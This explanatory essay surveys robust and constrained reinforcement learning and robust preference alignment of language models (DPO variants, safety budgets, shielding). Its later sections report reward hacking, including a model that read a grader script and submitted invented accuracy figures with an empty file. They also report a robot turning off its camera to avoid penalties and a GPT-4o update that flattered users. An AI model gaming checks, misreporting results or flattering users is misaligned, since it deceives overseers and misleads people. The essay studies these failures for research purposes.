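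Kalathil's work on landing drones on ships specifies the variations in physical terms. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Vision-based Ship Landing of UAVs* (2022), Saj, Lee and colleagues used domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator during training. They trained the policy under steady winds of up to 10 metres per second, sudden changes of up to 5 metres per second, and winds that rose and fell in cycles of 10 to 50 seconds. They also varied the errors in the drone's position estimates and the delays in its vision and controls. The policy learns to do well on average over the conditions it has met, and the method includes no adversary or worst-case theorem. A journal version followed in 2025, according to TICI's *Publications*, a list of work by Kalathil and his colleagues.

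The drone estimates its position by watching a stabilised horizon bar on the ship, as Navy helicopter pilots do. In simulation, when a crosswind suddenly rose to 5 metres per second, it drifted a third as far as under a conventional PID controller and recovered in under 2 seconds, compared with at least 15. When the wind changed in both strength and direction, it landed safely, which it could not do under the PID controller. Saj and colleagues then flew a real quadrotor onto a small model of a ship's platform while a drum fan blew at up to 5 metres per second from the side or diagonally. It landed safely in every scenario they report.

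These tests used real hardware, unlike RFQI's, but the fan's wind was within the range of the training winds, so the results provide little evidence about conditions outside that range. In a Texas A&M story (2023) about further work on the problem, Kalathil said that a main challenge is "the unpredictable nature of rough seas".

### Adding a safety budget

RFQI maximises the worst-case reward and has no separate safety constraint. A crash counts against a policy only by lowering its reward, which the theory assumes is known. A robust constrained Markov decision process adds the budget from the earlier sections. The goal is then to find the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those whose expected cost stays within budget under every model in the set.

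The usual Lagrangian methods, which put a weight on cost, can fail on this problem because they depend on the linear structure that makes an ordinary CMDP tractable. With an adversary, that structure disappears because the worst model depends on the policy, and the model that is worst for reward may not be the worst for cost. There may then be no weight that solves the problem.

Several groups found ways around this in 2025. Kalathil was not an author on any of their papers, but Kishan Panaganti, RFQI's first author, co-wrote one. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm that switches between two goals. If any worst-case cost is over its budget, or under it by too small a margin, the algorithm reduces the cost that is highest relative to its budget. Otherwise, it improves the worst-case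 reward. They prove that, after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², it finds a policy that stays within budget under every model in the set and comes within ε of the best reward.

That guarantee assumes that the best policy is under budget by a known margin and that a separate routine can evaluate any policy's worst case. Without the margin, the number of updates grows as 1/ε⁴ and the policy may exceed the budget by ε. In a test with six islands along an increasingly dangerous river, the algorithm was the only one to find a policy within budget. It took 49 seconds, compared with 191 seconds for an earlier method by Toshinori Kitamura and co-authors.

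*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also avoids relying on a cost weight. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps the weight and trains the policy against an adversarial transition model, with significant improvements in robustness tests.

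Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP*, then showed that the policies in this earlier work, including Ganguly's own, can be suboptimal because they depend only on the current state. In a version of their example, the agent first receives at random either one unit of reward or one unit of safety credit, then chooses which of the two to collect next. It must collect at least one unit of credit on average. An agent that remembers what it received can choose the other and always finish with one of each. Suppose the adversary can shift the first split from 50–50 to 60–40 either way. An agent without memory must then choose credit 60% of the time to meet the requirement when the first step gives credit only 40% of the time. If the first step instead gives reward only 40% of the time, this agent averages only 0.8 units of reward.

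Their remedy is to add the remaining budget to the state. Using the dual formula from Kalathil's work with Panaganti, they obtained the first sample guarantee for these problems that does not assume a ready-made optimiser. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the method needs *SAH*⁵/ε² samples from a simulator to come within ε on both reward and budget. For the earlier toy problem of 20 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, with ε = 0.1, that is 400 million samples, compared with 80 million, counted the same way, for the 2020 method without robustness. Having many constraints is a greater obstacle, because each one adds another budget to the state, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of constraints. This is a serious drawback for a power grid, where the 2020 method handled extra constraints with almost no added difficulty.

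All these budgets limit average cost. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, instead limit the highest cost along a trajectory. They prove that the cost-weight approach can fail here even without an adversary, and use a switching method like the one above. The best policy for their substitute problem exceeds the limit by at most ε. But their calculation averages over possible next states, so it strictly limits the peak only when the system is deterministic.

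In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) protect the agent both during and after learning. They estimate an uncertainty set from data and build a shield that starts with a permitted probability of breaking a safety rule. At each step, the shield allows only choices that keep the worst-case probability within what remains of that allowance. With high confidence, the set contains the real model, so the agent stays within the limit throughout. As data accumulate, the set shrinks and the shield permits more. This is another case of shrinking pessimism, and it requires data that represent the real system. If the data come from a faulty simulator, the set shrinks around the simulator's incorrect model.

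## Human preferences and the problem of a wrong objective

The algorithms in the last two sections protect against gaps in an agent's knowledge of how the world works. But an agent with perfect knowledge can still cause harm if its designers gave it the wrong objective. Reward misspecification means the stated reward fails to capture what the designers want. Reward hacking happens when an agent exploits this flaw to earn a high reward without doing what the designers intended.

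*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot can earn this reward by cleaning the office or by disabling its own vision so that it never finds a mess.

Language models that work as agents find similar shortcuts. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step computer tasks that they could solve honestly or cheat on. In one task, the agent had to prepare data, train a classifier and report its accuracy. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, read the script that checks submissions and found that it never loads the classifier. The model submitted invented accuracy figures and an empty file, and passed every automated check.

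R1-Zero exploited such flaws in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its architecture and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning. Thaman considers this strong evidence of an association between reinforcement learning and reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, calls it suggestive, which seems fairer because the two models differ in all of their later training. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight newer coding models on 20 tasks and found apparent reward hacking on 18 of the tasks.

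### A reward that the theorems take as given

Kalathil's control papers begin with an objective that someone has already chosen. In the zero-violation paper by Liu and colleagues, the agent learns a fixed reward and a fixed cost from noisy observations. The theory accounts for the agent's uncertainty about an action's reward, but not for the possibility that the reward itself is the wrong one. Panaganti and colleagues assume that the reward in RFQI is "known and deterministic". They remark that the reward could be given a similar uncertainty set, and that the analysis would be similar and the sample guarantee the same up to a constant factor.

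That extension would cover only errors within the chosen distance. Suppose the cleaning robot earns an average of 0.7 per step by cleaning, since new messes keep appearing, and 1 per step with its camera off. If the uncertainty set includes every reward within 0.2 of the stated one, the worst cases are 0.5 for cleaning and 0.8 for keeping the camera off, so the robot still turns off the camera. An equal allowance for every state and action lowers the value of every policy by the same amount, so it cannot change which policy is best. Sitting with the camera off is actually worth 0, so the stated reward is too high by 1. To cover that error without making every action look worthless, the designer would need a much wider allowance for that action than for cleaning, and a designer who knew this could correct the reward instead.

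Liu and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* when they explain why reinforcement learning needs safety constraints. The 2016 paper lists five problems and sorts them by origin. Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. The problem of scalable oversight arises when an objective takes too many resources to evaluate often. Safe exploration and robustness to distribution shift remain problems even when the objective is right, because the agent has to learn from limited data. For example, a cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and what it learns in an office might be dangerous in a factory.

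Kalathil's work on zero constraint violation addresses safe exploration, and his work on robustness addresses distribution shift. Both problems belong to the group in which the objective is already correct. Amodei and colleagues write that a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", and Kalathil's theorems mostly describe how quickly an agent approaches that limit.

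His framework comes closest to addressing the problem of side effects. If a robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its path. A designer could add a constraint against breaking vases, and Amodei and colleagues similarly suggest a "budget" for the robot's overall impact. They also suggest starting from a known safe but suboptimal policy, much as DOPE does. But nobody can list every possible side effect, and a general measure of impact is hard to define. For example, if impact means any change from the initial state, the robot will try to stop people from changing things. A CMDP can enforce a budget for side effects once somebody has found a good way to measure them.

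The problem of scalable oversight hardly arises in Kalathil's control papers, because the agent observes a reward after every action. A real cleaning robot, by contrast, should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray mobile phones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything.

### Learning from comparisons

Instead of writing down a reward, designers can infer what people want from their choices. Developers train language models to be helpful this way, and Kalathil has worked on the method with Panaganti and others. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, identify three weaknesses in such training. People's preferences are too diverse for a single reward function, so training tends to favour the majority. Annotators are inconsistent, and models learn shortcuts that score well without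 serving anyone's intent, which is known as reward hacking. The people who use a model may also have different preferences from those who supplied the data, because of region, demography, language or changing trends. The paper concentrates on this preference shift and leaves reward hacking to future work.

Here the policy is the language model, the state is a prompt and the action is a response. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and chooses one. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has a hidden reward and that the annotator prefers response 1 with probability σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*). If the rewards differ by 1, the annotator chooses the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time.

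Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to these choices and then trains the policy to maximise the estimated reward. A penalty, with weight β, keeps the policy close to a reference model, usually the same language model before this stage of training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. The best policy for any given reward has a known formula, and solving that formula for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for both responses and cancels out. The policy can therefore learn directly from each comparison by minimising

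−log σ( β log [π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to a response. The σ term is the probability that the policy's implied reward gives to the annotator's actual choice. A loss of 0.2 corresponds to a probability of 82%, and a loss of 1.2 to one of 30%.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to reward hacking. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DPO can lead to overlong answers with meaningless repetition. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that training on an imperfect reward gives results further from the ideal when the reward has larger errors or the penalty for departing from the reference model is weaker.

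### Training on the worst nearby data

Xu and colleagues make DPO robust in much the same way that RFQI makes control robust. The uncertainty set now contains distributions of training data, meaning prompts, pairs of responses and choices, and the goal is to find the policy parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of [ max over distributions *P* in the set of E(DPO loss under θ and *P*) ]

They measure distance in two ways, which leads to two algorithms. KLDPO uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in practice lets the adversary only reweight comparisons already in the data. If some annotators share the new users' tastes, the adversary can give their choices more weight, but it cannot add preferences that no annotator expressed.

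The practical version of KLDPO gives each comparison a weight proportional to

exp[(its loss − the average loss)/τ]

where the temperature τ controls how strongly the algorithm favours high losses. Suppose three comparisons have losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.2, and τ is 1. The average cancels out when the weights are scaled to add up to 1, so they are in the ratio 1 : 1 : e, or about 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. The loss that the policy tries to reduce rises from a plain average of 0.53 to 0.78, and more than half of the weight is on the annotator whom the policy predicts worst.

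The experiments with Meta's Llama models use much lower temperatures, between 0.005 and 0.1. At 0.1, the third comparison in the example would get more than 99.9% of the weight. But those experiments also set β to 0.01, which tends to keep the losses near 0.69, so the actual weights are probably far more even. In the exact problem, the radius of the set determines the temperature. The algorithm fixes the temperature instead, so the size of the set it guards against varies during training.

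WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the data move, so the adversary can alter the comparisons. The practical version adds a penalty to the DPO loss for sensitivity to small changes in the input. Since words are discrete, the algorithm considers small changes in the numerical vectors that represent them. The annotator's choice stays the same, so WDPO mainly discourages judgements that depend on slight differences in the text. This is only loosely related to adapting to a new group of users with different tastes. The mathematical result behind the practical version also assumes a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* comparisons, but the gap between two populations does not shrink as a developer collects more data from one of them.

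The main theorems concern the exact min-max problem and assume a log-linear policy, in which the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ · ψ) for a known list ψ of features of the prompt and response. They also assume that the data vary enough in every feature under every distribution in the set, a condition that Xu and colleagues call moderately restrictive. With high probability, the distance between the learned parameters and the best robust parameters falls in proportion to *n*^(−1/4). Halving this distance takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times for ordinary DPO, whose rate is *n*^(−1/2).

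The constants are large too. With β = 0.1, parameter vectors of length at most 1, a coverage constant of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound for WDPO exceeds the largest possible error until there are about 27 million comparisons.

Xu and colleagues left open whether a faster rate was possible. Sahu and Wells (2026) have since proved, in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, that WDPO and KLDPO also achieve *n*^(−1/2), apart from logarithmic terms, so the slower rate was a weakness of the earlier proof. Both results only bound how closely the learned policy approaches the best policy for whatever set the designer chose, and neither shows that future users' preferences lie inside that set.

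### What the experiments found

All the preferences in the experiments come from reward models rather than from human users with different tastes. In the smallest test, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on preferences that gave a weight of 0.9 to fear and 0.1 to anger in the text, then evaluated it on mixtures that gave anger increasing weight. DPO did best near the training mixture and got much worse as the mixture changed, while WDPO and KLDPO remained stable.

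A larger test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about a billion parameters, and ArmoRM, a reward model that scores responses on 19 qualities such as honesty and verbosity. The researchers trained the language model on three different pairs of equally weighted qualities. For each pair, they evaluated it on five measures, three of which it had not trained on. Both robust methods outperformed DPO on all five measures for every pair. These two tests are the most direct evidence that the methods can handle preference shift, at least when the new preferences are made from qualities that a reward model already scores.

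For the third test, the researchers generated ten responses to each prompt and used ArmoRM's overall score to pick the best and worst as a training pair. They then tested models of three sizes on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public set of tests for instruction following (IFEval), difficult reasoning (BBH), mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), reasoning about stories (MuSR) and general knowledge (MMLU). The best possible score is 1.

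| Model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 1B, KLDPO (τ = 0.1) | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| 1B, KLDPO (τ = 0.05) | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| 1B, WDPO (ρ₀ = 0.01) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1B, WDPO (ρ₀ = 0.005) | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
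| 3B, DPO | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 3B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3B, WDPO (ρ₀ = 0.005) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 8B, DPO | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.005) | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| 8B, KLDPO (τ = 0.01) | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The number ρ₀ sets the strength of WDPO's penalty. The DPO figures for the 1B model are from two epochs (passes through the data), which was DPO's best stopping point. WDPO needs two gradient calculations per step, and the team lacked the computing power to run it on the 8B model.

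KLDPO's clearest gain is in instruction following, at every model size. Its high mathematics scores for the two larger models are harder to interpret, because the comparison leaves out the original Llama models. KLDPO may have improved their mathematics or only done less harm than DPO. The 8B model scored only 0.03 with DPO, less than the 1B model's 0.08, so DPO had probably damaged something specific, such as how the model lays out its answers.

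Many of the other differences are only 0.01 or 0.02, reported without margins of error, and some results are worse. All the robust 1B models scored below DPO on GPQA and MuSR. On the 8B model, KLDPO lowered the MuSR score from 0.44 to 0.34 or 0.36, mainly because the score on a subtask about where people believe objects to be fell from 0.40 to 0.26. Across all 39 subtasks, the 8B model with τ = 0.01 beat DPO on 22, lost on 13 and tied on 4. Most of these tests have right answers, so they provide little evidence about users whose preferences have changed.

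### Other robust methods

Mandal and co-authors developed robust versions of RLHF and DPO at about the same time, using total variation, the distance also used in RFQI. According to Xu and colleagues, Mandal and co-authors show that training converges but do not bound the error in the policy's parameters. Sahu and Wells replace DPO's loss with a regression on the difference in reward between two responses. Their method outperformed earlier robust methods on the emotion and ArmoRM tests and on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

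KL reweighting treats labelling mistakes the same way as the preferences of a neglected minority. In the three-comparison example, the comparison with a loss of 1.2 might be either, and it gets a weight of 0.58 in both cases. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, warn that a few noisy examples can therefore dominate training. Their remedy, DoRA, trains classifiers to estimate how closely each response resembles those that people prefer, and gives less weight to examples that score poorly. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, it raised DPO's win rate from 72.9% to 75.4% with Llama 8B, but only from 74.8% to 75.4% with Mistral 7B. Robust DPO, an earlier method for mislabelled data, reached 77.8% with Mistral. DoRA also needs a trusted sample of what the target users prefer, which a developer may not have for future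 users.

Two other papers come closer to the problem of a wrong objective. In *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) assume that the observed feedback differs from people's true preferences, and they optimise for the worst case in an uncertainty set around the source of that feedback. In *Doubly robust alignment for large language models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) design a method that converges on the right answer as long as either the preference model or the reference policy is right.

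### Constraints and biased feedback

The constrained approach helps when the objective is hard to specify, because the designer can set a separate limit on harm instead of guessing how heavily to penalize it. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, applied this approach to language models by learning a reward for helpfulness and a separate cost for harm, then maximizing the reward subject to a limit on the cost. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) object that this limits only the expected cost. Their method requires stochastic dominance, which means the probability of exceeding any level of cost must be no higher than under a reference distribution. If the reference always costs 5, a policy that costs 0 or 10 with equal probability fails this test, although it would meet a limit of 5 on the expected cost.

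But a cost can be misspecified as easily as a reward. If the cleaning robot is penalized for each breakage its camera records, turning off the camera also removes the cost. A learned cost model has errors of its own, and optimizing a policy for reward under a budget favors answers whose harm the model underestimates. Stochastic dominance does not help, because it controls only the distribution of the measured cost.

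Preference data can also be wrong without any shift in population. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's own users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users had gone well, and although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, OpenAI launched the update. It began withdrawing it three days later.

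Robust training on such ratings would have limited value, because it can make the model indifferent between a flattering answer and a candid one but can't make it prefer the candid one, however large the radius. Suppose 80% of ratings favour the flattering answer, although most users would want candour on reflection. Ordinary DPO learns to predict the flattering choice with 80% probability. If the adversary can shift the share of ratings by 10 percentage points either way, the robust prediction is 70%, so the model still favours flattery. If the adversary can shift it by 30 points or more, the prediction is 50%. It goes no lower, because a model that leaned toward candour would do worse if users really do prefer flattery.

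In both documented cases, the remedy changed the measurement. OpenAI withdrew the update and began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. Thaman closed loopholes in the test environment, for example by removing the agents' access to files that contained the answers. This cut the rate of exploits by 88% without reducing the models' success at the tasks.
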